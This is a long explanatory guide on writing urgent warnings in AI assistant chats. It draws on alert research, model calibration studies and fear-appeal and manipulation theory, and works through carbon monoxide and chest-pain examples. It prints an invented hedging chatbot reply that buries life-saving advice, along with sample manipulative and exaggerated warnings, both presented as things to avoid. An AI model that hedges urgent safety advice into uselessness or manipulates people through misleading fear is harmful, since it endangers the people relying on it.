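The paper's title credits completeness, but the lexicon messages also did better than existing messages that were complete, so wording or layout must have contributed. The advice may have mattered too. In the police example, the lexicon message told people to avoid the area around a street corner, while the incomplete one told them to stay inside, lock the doors and not answer a knock. People may well feel more confident about avoiding a corner than about staying behind a locked door.

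Developers could still borrow the idea by giving an assistant checked sentences for carbon monoxide, stroke and ketoacidosis, so it doesn't have to improvise them. The lexicon won't supply all of these, since it covers toxic fumes but has no entry for carbon monoxide in a home. Sutton, Olson and Waugh also note in its supplement that nobody had tested their example templates with the public.

### Which elements matter most

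In a 2014 report for the US Department of Homeland Security, *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues removed one element at a time from a radiation warning. Each of 468 people read and rated one version. The table shows the share of readers who scored in the upper half on each measure.

| Version | Knew what to do | Understood the risk | Felt at risk | Would look for more information first |
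|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |

When the message left out guidance, readers didn't know what to do and were more inclined to find out. Readers underestimated the risk and were less likely to think it applied to them if the message left out the hazard. Both effects were statistically significant. The versions without a source or a time scored better than the complete one on most measures, but only about 78 people read each version, and those differences could easily be chance.

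Telling people when the hazard will arrive still matters. The "time" in these alerts was instead the hour at which the warning expired, which confused people in the report's focus groups. One asked why radiation would be gone by nine o'clock. The report also surveyed people in Boulder, Colorado, who had received phone alerts during a flood in September 2013. Those who had been told more about when the flood would arrive began avoiding flooded areas sooner, and no other element of the message was significantly linked to how long people took to do so. *Optimizing imminent threat mobile alerts to motivate protective action* (Wood, 2015) therefore ranks the time until the event as quite important and the expiry time as less so.

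How much each element matters probably also depends on the danger. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for a wildfire and a chemical release, removing the source, the hazard and its impact, the location, the time or the guidance from the warnings. They found that the same omission had different effects for the two hazards. That seems reasonable, since most people can guess what to do about a wildfire, but few know whether to run from a chemical cloud or shut the windows.

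Being specific helps even when people have only seconds to read. In *Testing the Effects of Increased Message Specificity for Earthquake Early Warning* (Sutton and Wood, 2022), six experiments with 2,401 people showed that alerts worked better when they gave more precise information about where the earthquake was, when the shaking would arrive and how strong it would be. Messages telling people to "be aware" left them confused and frustrated. People preferred alerts with maps, but those alerts did worse, so a developer shouldn't choose between warnings by asking users which they like.

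### Order and length

Bean, Liu and colleagues also tested six ways of ordering the information in a 90-character alert on 218 people. The order in use at the time began with the hazard and ended with the source. The most promising alternative began with the source and the guidance, and 57% of its readers scored in the upper half for understanding and deciding, compared with 48% for the existing order. With about 36 people per order, that difference amounts to roughly three people and was not statistically significant.

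When a 1,380-character message put the guidance before the hazard, focus groups had to read through a list of steps without knowing what had happened. "I have no idea why until the end of the message," one participant complained. *The Warning Lexicon* now recommends that 360-character alerts give the source, hazard, location, guidance and time, in that order.

An assistant can avoid most of this problem by keeping the action and the reason so close together that their order hardly matters. "Get everyone outside now. Your boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide" takes a few seconds to read. The action is safer to put first, because a reader who stops after one sentence will still know what to do.

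In a laboratory experiment with 155 people, readers understood longer messages much better than short ones. Of those who read the 1,380-character message, 80% scored in the upper half on understanding, against 33% for the standard 90-character alert. Readers of the longer message were also less inclined to look for more information. But these people had come to a laboratory to read messages, whereas most students in the campus study read only a few words of an alert. Emergency managers in one focus group preferred 140 characters because they doubted that the public would read more. Unlike a phone alert, an assistant can give a short message first and then a longer one.

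### Better understanding and faster action

All of these experiments asked people to rate a message about an imaginary event. *The Warning Lexicon* defends this by arguing that people overestimate what they would do in an emergency, and that an experiment can't reproduce the smoke, the neighbours or the missing car keys. Sutton, Kuligowski and colleagues add in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Disaster Warning Messages* that immediate compliance isn't always the right goal, because people may need to consider their own circumstances. That point is fair for a hurricane two days away, but less persuasive for carbon monoxide, because almost everyone should leave at once.

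The Boulder survey is a rare check on whether higher ratings go with faster action. Residents who had understood their first alert better started avoiding flooded areas and checking the local news sooner, but the correlations were only −0.13 and −0.16, respectively. Understanding accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how long people took, and they were recalling those times many months later. A clearer message is worth having, but it may make less difference than the experiments suggest.

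### Writing the warning in a chat

A warning in a chat should open with an instruction that contains a verb, and give each further instruction its own sentence. Cutting words that seem dispensable can confuse readers. One test message in the Homeland Security report shortened "take shelter" to "shelter" and put it right after the source, so that it read "Denver PD Shelter now". Some readers thought they should look for a shelter run by the Denver police.

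People misunderstand technical terms in similar ways. One woman thought that "US DHS", the Department of Homeland Security, looked like something stamped on meat. When people in Boulder who had heard the instruction to proceed to higher ground were asked how far above the creek that meant, their answers ranged from 0 to 500 feet. In written testimony to the US Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton (2025) reports that many people can't tell an "evacuation warning" (get ready to leave) from an "evacuation order" (leave now). An assistant relaying either one should keep the official name so that the user can check it, and explain what it means.

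The reason should follow in one line that names the danger and what it can do. The message should leave out other topics, including the one the user asked about, because a user who gets several suggestions at once has to work out which is urgent. No experiment has tested this directly, but people in the British study of medical chatbots had trouble picking out the right suggestion.

Source and location need less space in a conversation than in a phone alert. The user knows who is replying, but an assistant passing on an official warning should name the agency and the time it issued the warning. The assistant can take the location from the user's own words, such as "your boiler" or "the house". These are better than "in this area". The Boulder alert used that phrase, and 29% of recipients thought the alert probably wasn't meant for them.

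Everything else can wait until the person is moving. Someone standing outside with a phone has time to read about symptoms and engineers.

### Speech and other languages

A listener can't go back over a spoken warning and may miss the start of it. In Boulder, where the outdoor sirens also broadcast a spoken message, more than a fifth of the surveyed alert recipients who heard the sirens did not hear the words. A home speaker should therefore repeat the warning. It can name the danger before the action if the name is short, as in "Carbon monoxide. Get everyone outside now," because someone who misses the first two words still hears the instruction.

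Negative instructions are risky when people may hear only part of them. The Boulder broadcast ended with "Do not cross Boulder Creek", which becomes the opposite advice if wind drowns out the first two words. "Stay outside" is safer than "Don't go back in" for the same reason. The lexicon uses capital letters to stress words such as "NOW", but listeners can't hear capitals, so the wording of a spoken warning has to convey the urgency. A deaf user needs a flashing light or a vibrating phone as well. In its guidance on chemical accidents, FEMA, the US emergency agency, asks authorities to plan for people with impaired sight or hearing and for people who don't speak English.

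Researchers know little about warning people across a language barrier, as Sutton told Congress, and the lexicon exists only in English. But an assistant can answer in the user's language. If the man with the boiler writes in Polish, the warning should be in Polish, but it should also include the English words "carbon monoxide", because he may have to say them to an English-speaking operator.

Short, complete sentences are probably easier to translate correctly than clipped ones. "Shelter" confused readers in Denver because it can mean a place or an action, and a translator has to choose one. Developers could ask fluent speakers to check translated warnings about common dangers for mistakes before an emergency.

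### Training a model to write warnings

In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for teaching language models to write public warnings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to turn cases from archived US alerts and a database of terrorist attacks into sequences of events. The model then wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for each event, following expert advice on tone and official US advice on what to do. It also wrote three deliberately worse versions, one with a poor tone, one with poor instructions and one with both. The dataset contains more than 400,000 messages about nearly 18,000 crises of 13 types.

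Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the good messages and found wrong advice in five. That rate is low, but it would mean about 500 messages with wrong advice among the roughly 100,000 good ones, and a model trained on the data could learn from them. Human judges nearly always preferred the good messages to the ones with both faults, which is unsurprising because the faults were added deliberately. Nobody tested whether readers would respond better to the good messages. The researchers also found that models writing about an unfamiliar type of crisis depended on having the official safety advice in the prompt, so an assistant would probably need it too.

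The weakest part of the recipe is an instruction to "avoid alarming terms". It is meant to prevent panic, which is rare, and it may remove the explanation of why people should act. In the paper's own example, about landslide risk in Washington State, the first good message in the series warns of "saturated ground conditions" and asks people to stay alert for updates, but never mentions landslides. The lexicon's template for the same hazard states that landslides can happen quickly and cause injury or death.

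The instruction sensibly discourages headings like "Saturated Ground Chaos!", which appears on one of the bad versions. But while "chaos" exaggerates, "death" may accurately describe what the hazard can do. A model following the instruction might describe a boiler hazard as "air quality concerns". FEMA's guidance is better because it tells authorities neither to overstate nor to understate the facts. A developer could replace the instruction with "Name the most serious harm that could realistically happen, in plain words, and don't exaggerate it".

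### Rewriting a warning about carbon monoxide

Suppose that the man who wants a letter to his landlord gets this reply, invented here but typical of a cautious chatbot:

> I'm sorry to hear about your boiler, and I'm happy to help with your letter. First, a yellow flame can sometimes mean incomplete combustion, which in some circumstances may be linked to elevated CO levels. Headaches have many possible causes, including stress and poor sleep, though they can occasionally be related to CO exposure. You might consider improving ventilation, having a qualified engineer inspect the boiler and installing a CO detector. If your symptoms persist or you are concerned, you should leave the property and contact the relevant emergency service. I am an AI and cannot diagnose gas leaks. Here is a draft of your letter.

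Nothing in it is false, and it even includes the right advice, about 90 words in.

The AI should cut the sympathy, the disclaimer and the letter from the warning first. The students in the campus study read only a few words of their alerts, and a man who wants a letter will skip to it.

The next revision moves the advice to leave to the top and removes its conditions. Removing the guidance from the radiation warning cut the share of readers who scored well on knowing what to do from 52% to 17%, and guidance can't help a reader who never reaches it. "If you are concerned" also leaves the man to make a decision that the assistant should have made for him. The draft now begins "Evacuate the property and contact the relevant emergency service."

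The reply still offers three other things to do, all easier than waking a family and standing in the rain. Better ventilation is the most dangerous suggestion because he might open a window and stay. The inspection and the detector are good ideas, but they can wait until next week. All three should be cut because the British chatbot users did badly when they had several suggestions to choose from.

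People have misread "US DHS" and "higher ground", so the AI should replace official language with plain words. "Evacuate the property" becomes "Get everyone out of the house", "CO" becomes "carbon monoxide", and "the relevant emergency service" becomes the gas emergency line, with its number.

He can't tell from "elevated levels" what the gas does. When the radiation warning left out the hazard, the share of readers who scored well on understanding the risk fell from 55% to 33%. The new version therefore states that carbon monoxide can kill. It keeps "may" because the assistant doesn't know whether there is a leak.

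He already blames his headache on a bad night, so the sentence about headaches having many causes gives him a reason to ignore the warning. The message should instead mention his own flame and his own headache, because so many people in Boulder thought a general alert was meant for somebody else.

The original message also doesn't mention timing. The Boulder survey linked information about timing to faster action, so the first sentence now includes the word "now". A warning that simply expired confused the focus groups, so the last sentence tells him who can end this warning.

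> Get everyone out of the house now. Your boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide, a gas that can kill you. The boiler's yellow flame and your headache are warning signs. Once you're outside, call the gas emergency line. Stay out until they tell you it's safe.

This version has 46 words, and the first seven are enough to act on. Nobody has tested it against the original, and the findings behind it come mostly from people rating alerts about radiation and floods.

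When he replies from outside, the assistant can ask whether anyone is faint, confused or being sick, and tell him to call an ambulance if so. The letter can wait, and will need redrafting because a suspected carbon monoxide leak is a much more serious complaint than a boiler that keeps going out.

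## Saying how certain the AI is

In the rewritten boiler warning, the assistant says that carbon monoxide "may" be leaking but gives a firm instruction to get out. This is consistent because the assistant can be unsure whether there is a danger and still be sure what people should do. An assistant that confuses these two kinds of doubt will either claim to know more than it does or give an instruction so tentative that people ignore it.

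### Probability, severity and time

A warning has to convey how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon the person must act. Any of these can be high while the others are low.

| Situation | How likely is serious harm? | How bad could it be? | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness in someone at low risk of a heart attack | Unlikely | Fatal | Now |
| A mole that has changed shape | Unlikely | Fatal | Within days or weeks |
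| A tooth with a small cavity | Unlikely | Painful, rarely dangerous | Within weeks |
| A wildfire moving towards the house | Likely | Fatal | Now |

Everyday words blur these distinctions. "A serious risk" can mean a high chance of something unpleasant or a small chance of death, and people may take "urgent" to mean "likely". Institutions blur them too. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes much of the resulting alarm to confusion between whether processed meat can cause cancer and how much it raises the chance.

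"Probably harmless, but go now" sounds contradictory only if urgency means probability. Suppose a man has chest tightness after moving furniture, and the chance of a heart attack is 3%. The assistant could write:

> Go to the emergency department now, and don't drive yourself. This is probably a strained muscle, but there is about a 3% chance that it's a heart attack, which could kill you if you wait.

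Of 100 people in his position, 97 would make the trip and learn that their hearts were fine. The advice would still have been right for all 100 under the cost-loss rule.

### Experiments with numbers and advice

Psychologists have long stressed how badly people reason about probability, which raises the question of whether to include the 3%. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested whether people can use such numbers, with an earlier version of the road-salting game from their study of false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes this research in detail.

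In this version, students could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $6,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Others saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold.

People who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions. Their expected losses were $205 to $223 a night above the lowest possible, compared with $330 for people who saw only the temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more, though their average ratings were still below 3 out of 5. Advice alone made no significant difference to decisions or trust, and on average people stopped following it after only three nights. The advantage of seeing the chance of freezing disappeared among students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts.

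LeClerc then tried explaining the advice, either by showing the arithmetic or by describing the long-run benefit, but neither improved decisions or trust. People did make better decisions when given the advice and the chance of freezing than when given the temperature alone. The improved compliance in the false-alarm version of the game was a rise from 1.11 to 1.20 in the score for well-judged advice, where 1 means that people behaved as if they had never seen the advice. But the score also counts nights when the advice was not to salt, so the rise doesn't show that numbers make people more willing to take precautions.

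These students were paid a few dollars for playing well, and nobody was in danger. Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numbers don't depend on higher education, which makes it somewhat more likely that the results apply to other people.

### What people take "likely" to mean

Words seem friendlier than numbers but are less precise. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review research showing that people vary widely in how they interpret the same verbal term, and that experts and the public often interpret it differently. But people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread them, and Mileti and Sorensen found that some people even take 50% to mean that an event is certain.

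An accurate word for a probability can also mislead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, so a 3% chance of a heart attack would count as very unlikely. A man who reads that will probably not seek help. An assistant that uses such a word should give the number and the consequence in the same sentence.

Language models also have trouble with these words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and asked them to choose from seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices differed from reference values based on expert scales by 8 percentage points on average. Most of the others, many of them small models, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

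The models were much worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the outcome was. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, or 0.57 under a different definition. It used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. A 3% risk calculated from thousands of similar patients deserves more confidence than a 3% guess, but readers can't tell which one they have been given unless the assistant tells them. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Urgent warnings are most likely to be needed in those conversations.

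### Does doubt give people a reason to wait?

Some people who write warnings prefer not to mention uncertainty, because someone who hears that the chance of danger is only 20% has an excuse to stay put. The road-salting experiments partly support them. On nights when the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

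The results don't support LeClerc's suggestion that adding advice to the number solves this problem. Students who saw both failed to salt on 60% of those nights if the number was a percentage and 51% if it was a number of days out of 100. Students who saw only the temperature failed to salt on 55%. The students may have waited for too high a probability before salting. Of 155 who saw a probability, only two reported using the costs to work out when to salt. Those who saw percentages and named a cut-off gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the correct figure.

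Another of LeClerc's experiments is the closest to a heart-attack warning, because it concerned a rare and costly event. The 286 students had to decide whether to pay $2,000 for a special treatment that would prevent a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 0°F (−18°C) or below one night. All of them saw a temperature forecast. One group also saw the percentage chance of extreme cold, and another also saw how the odds compared with a typical winter night, such as "9.5 times greater". The last three columns show how many people in each group paid for the treatment.

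| Chance of extreme cold | Was treatment worthwhile? | Saw percentage | Saw only temperature | Saw comparison with typical night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 29% | 83% | 91% |

The percentage made people less likely to act at every level of risk. Each figure comes from only about two dozen people making one decision, but a gap as large as that between 18% and 74% is far too large to be chance. The comparison with a typical night led many more people to act, including 41% of those who had no good reason to.

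So the worry is justified for a bare percentage attached to a rare danger, and a 3% chance is well below the lowest that LeClerc tested. That doesn't make it right to hide the doubt. A man who hears that he is having a heart attack, and then learns that he pulled a muscle, has good reason to distrust the next warning. A better response is to give the percentage some context. If it's true, the assistant can add that 3% is many times the usual risk for someone his age. It should give both figures, because "ten times the usual risk" can describe something that is still very rare. (Exaggerating a danger to get people moving is a separate question.)

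Saying "about 3 in 100 people with these symptoms are having a heart attack" may be slightly safer than saying "3%". LeClerc found no overall difference between percentages and days out of 100, but in both experiments that compared them, people who saw days out of 100 skipped fewer worthwhile precautions.

### How to obtain a model's confidence

Researchers have three main ways to measure how confident a language model is in an answer. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can change with the wording of the request.

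The second uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it has to answer A, B, C or D and gives "B" a probability of 0.7, its confidence in B is 70%. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens. Developers don't always release these probabilities.

The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 attempts, so the confidence is 0.6. That paper cites earlier evidence that agreement is often better calibrated than stated confidence. But *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. In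 13 of 16 runs, ChatGPT Health gave the advice that the Mount Sinai doctors considered dangerous for the asthma patient, so by this method it would have been 81% confident in that advice. Repeated runs also take extra time or computing power.

It's hard to say whether an AI's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two for five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read the token probabilities. This raised the average token confidence from 15% to 73% and changed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A developer who reads that one method works better needs to check that the test used the same prompt as the product.

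### How well calibrated the models are

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

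Some recent models state confidence close to their actual accuracy. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and stated an average confidence of 81%. The older GPT-4o was right 78% of the time but stated 91%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right half the time but stated 99%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A home monitor that relies on such a model shouldn't show the model's stated confidence to anyone.

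Calibration gets worse when information is missing, as it usually is in an emergency. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong answers 81% of the time, with an average confidence of 69% across all its choices. This test is a little unfair, since the questions still contained all their clinical details. But in a separate test, warning the models that details might be missing hardly changed their confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations and found them unstable, partly because the estimate depends on whether the patient has said enough as well as on whether the diagnosis is right.

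An AI's confidence can also be less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The models in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) had average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Training helps, but more error remains on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training cut calibration error for a method based on repeated answers. The error fell from 18 to 10 points on familiar kinds of questions and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones.

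Models estimate probabilities much better when they have comparable cases to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 points when models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of similar agents. This suggests giving an assistant real figures, such as how often people with a certain set of symptoms turn out to be having a heart attack. But models may still struggle with extremes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes the further they went beyond what had been observed, while the models' estimates stayed clustered near the middle.

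None of these studies measured calibration for dangers with a probability of 1% or 3%, and an assistant could make serious errors in that range and still score well on the usual measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 100 emergencies, suppose an assistant puts the risk at 1% in 100 conversations where it is really 30%, and is perfectly calibrated in all the others. Its calibration error is only (100 ÷ 100,000) × 0.29, or about 0.03 percentage points. But with a warning threshold of 2%, it would give no warning in those 100 conversations and would miss 30 of the 100 emergencies. An assistant that put the risk at 0.1% in every conversation would have no calibration error and would never warn anyone. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately among the conversations that look most dangerous, and among known emergencies that the assistant rated as safe.

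Buyers usually can't look these figures up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. It also notes that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant tends to worsen its calibration, even when its answers improve.

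### How stated confidence changes what people do

People respond to an AI's confidence, which helps only if the confidence is justified. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether 40 strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI, a conventional prediction program rather than a language model, that was right 80% of the time. People without help got 78% right, those who saw only the AI's answers got 79%, and those who also saw its confidence got 82.5%.

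The researchers had chosen the AI's eight wrong answers so that it was suitably unsure about four and overconfident about the other four. People who saw the AI's confidence were less likely than those who saw only its answers to follow the wrong answers it was unsure about, but more likely to follow the ones it was overconfident about.

An AI's confidence also affects how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI was more certain, though only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which this effect lasted after the AI was removed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people almost stopped answering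 "I don't know" when they could consult an AI, even though its advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored their caution.

These experiments involved quizzes and guesses, so applying them to emergencies is an inference. They suggest that overconfident reassurance is especially dangerous. A woman who isn't sure about her chest pain might call a nurse, but if an assistant confidently tells her it's indigestion, she may stop doubting and not call. An assistant therefore needs at least as much evidence to give an all-clear as to give a warning, and it should say so if it can't rule out the danger.

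### Putting the doubt in the reason

Both of these replies to someone with chest pain contain the word "might":

> Go to the emergency department now. This might be a heart attack.

> You might want to consider getting your chest pain checked.

In the first, "might" describes the illness, which is uncertain. In the second, it describes the decision, and the reader isn't told what the danger is or whether to go. A good rule is to put the uncertainty in the reason, keep the action definite and say what would change the assessment. No study has tested the whole rule, though it fits the finding that "be aware" left readers of earthquake alerts confused. But the road-salting results show that people may still ignore clear advice when the stated risk is low.

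A warning can include a condition without hedging, as long as the person can check the condition. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is definite because someone with diabetes can read their ketone level off a meter, whereas "if you're concerned" gives them nothing to check. When the assistant isn't sure which action is best, it can still be definite about the next step, such as calling a poison control centre before doing anything else.

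When the assistant says what would change its assessment, it should name evidence that can settle the question, and the person should usually get to safety before seeking that evidence. For chest pain, the evidence is a heart tracing and blood tests at the hospital. Fading pain isn't enough, because heart attack pain can come and go. The assistant should also say what would make the situation more urgent.

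The assistant should give a figure such as 3% only if it comes from something better than the model's own guess, such as a tested medical risk score or an official forecast. Without one, the message to the man who moved the furniture could read:

> Go to the emergency department now, and don't drive yourself. This is probably a strained muscle, but I can't rule out a heart attack, which could kill you if you wait. The hospital can check with a heart tracing and blood tests. Go even if the pain fades. If it spreads, or you feel faint, sweaty or short of breath, call an ambulance.

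People will still ask the assistant how sure it is. If the man with the boiler does, it can answer, "I'm not sure there's a leak, but I am sure you should be outside while someone checks." Insisting that there is a leak would be dishonest, and saying only that it could be wrong might send him back indoors.

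## Conveying urgency without manipulating

The man with the boiler may read an accurate warning and stay where he is. An assistant could try to get him to leave by describing, perhaps honestly, what carbon monoxide does to sleeping children. It could also tell him that the gas is definitely there, but that would be dishonest because the assistant can't be certain.

Most research on frightening messages is about health campaigns on risks such as smoking and HIV, where people have weeks or years to respond, so we can only infer how its findings apply to a gas leak.

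### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change behaviour. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model to explain why only some of these messages work. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can do it (self-efficacy).

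People who think they can protect themselves from a danger act to control it, but those who don't think so try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or dismiss the message as manipulation.

Suppose the woman with diabetes reads that ketoacidosis could kill her, but can't see how to miss a shift and still pay the rent. She may decide that she has her flatmate's stomach bug after all, which wouldn't require her to do anything. According to the model, a more graphic account of ketoacidosis would make this denial more likely. The AI would do better to tell her that the hospital can treat the condition with insulin and fluids, and to offer to write the message to her manager.

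*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who got the fear appeal would score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If the same shift applied to an urgent warning that 30% of people would otherwise act on, about 41% would act.

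The effect was about twice as large when the message included a statement about efficacy (0.43) as when it didn't (0.21). Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people need to take only once, which suits a warning to leave the house. But messages without efficacy statements still helped on average, and the analysis found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. These results are hard to reconcile with Witte's prediction that threat without efficacy leads to denial.

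Critics object that the average hides the cases that matter. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only the few experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (by 0.71). Kok, Peters and colleagues went further in *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence* (2018), calling the belief in fear appeals false. White and Albarracín, the second of whom worked on the 2015 analysis, replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in experiments.

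The narrower analysis is a better test of the theory, and the broader one is less likely to rest on a few odd results. Both sides found that efficacy helps, and a sentence about it takes a few seconds to read, so a warning should include one whichever side is right. They disagree about what to expect when the assistant has no good action to offer. More fear may do nothing in that case, so the assistant should look for something the person can do, even if it is only to call someone who knows more.

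### Capitals, tone and repetition

A writer can also convey urgency without adding information. In *Improving Auditory Warning Design* (Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis, 1991), listeners rated faster and higher-pitched warning sounds as more urgent. *The Perceived Urgency of Speech-Based Warnings* (Hellier, Edworthy and colleagues, 2002) found that word choice and an urgent tone of voice both raised the ratings of spoken warnings. These experiments measured how urgent a warning seemed, and people may still not act on a warning that seems urgent.

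Capitals add emphasis only when the surrounding text is in lowercase. The US National Weather Service wrote its forecasts entirely in capitals for decades, a habit left over from teleprinters, so readers couldn't tell from the capitals whether a forecast was dangerous. When it switched to ordinary type in 2016, it let forecasters keep capitals for emphasis in extremely dangerous situations. An assistant can likewise put "NOW" in capitals, but a whole message in capitals is harder to read and doesn't make any word stand out.

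Repeating a warning helps people who missed it, but it helps less when someone has read it and disagrees, because repeating it doesn't answer their objection. If someone asks whether they could just open a window, repeating "Get out now" more loudly ignores a question they need answered before they will move.

A shout or a flashing screen implies that the person has minutes to act, so it misleads someone who has weeks, even when every word in the message is true. Such cues should therefore match the deadline, not the severity. For example, an AI should not use capitals to warn about a mole that has changed shape, because the person has time to book an appointment. A countdown to a tsunami's forecast arrival is honest, unlike the countdowns that online shops use for offers that never end.

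### What counts as manipulation

In this context, manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about the details. Consider again the man with chest tightness after moving furniture, whose chance of a heart attack is 3%. An assistant could frighten him with the truth:

> Go to the emergency department now. This is probably a strained muscle, but there's about a 3% chance that it's a heart attack, which could kill you if you wait.

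It could use a true statement to give him a misleading picture:

> Go to the emergency department now. Men have felt this after lifting something heavy, blamed a muscle and died that night.

Or it could exaggerate:

> Go to the emergency department now. You're having a heart attack.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) treats influence as manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The table applies each account to the three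 messages.

| Message | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening but true | Not manipulative, because his fear fits the danger | Not manipulative, because he can see the reason and the odds | Not manipulative, because he has what he needs to weigh the trip |
| True but misleading | Manipulative, because it makes a 3% chance feel like a likely death | Manipulative, because he can't see what it omits, and vivid stories distort judgements of risk | Manipulative, because the story takes the place of the odds |
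| Exaggerated | Manipulative, because the assistant tries to plant a belief that it doesn't hold | Manipulative, because the false belief is itself a hidden influence | Manipulative, because he deliberates about a situation he isn't in |

The accounts agree here but differ in less clear cases. Suppose an assistant miscalculates a risk as 90% and honestly reports that figure. On Noggle's account, this is a mistake and not manipulation, because the assistant is trying to make the man's belief match its own estimate. Noggle's account was written for people, and whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is disputed, but a developer can still compare the warning with the model's estimate.

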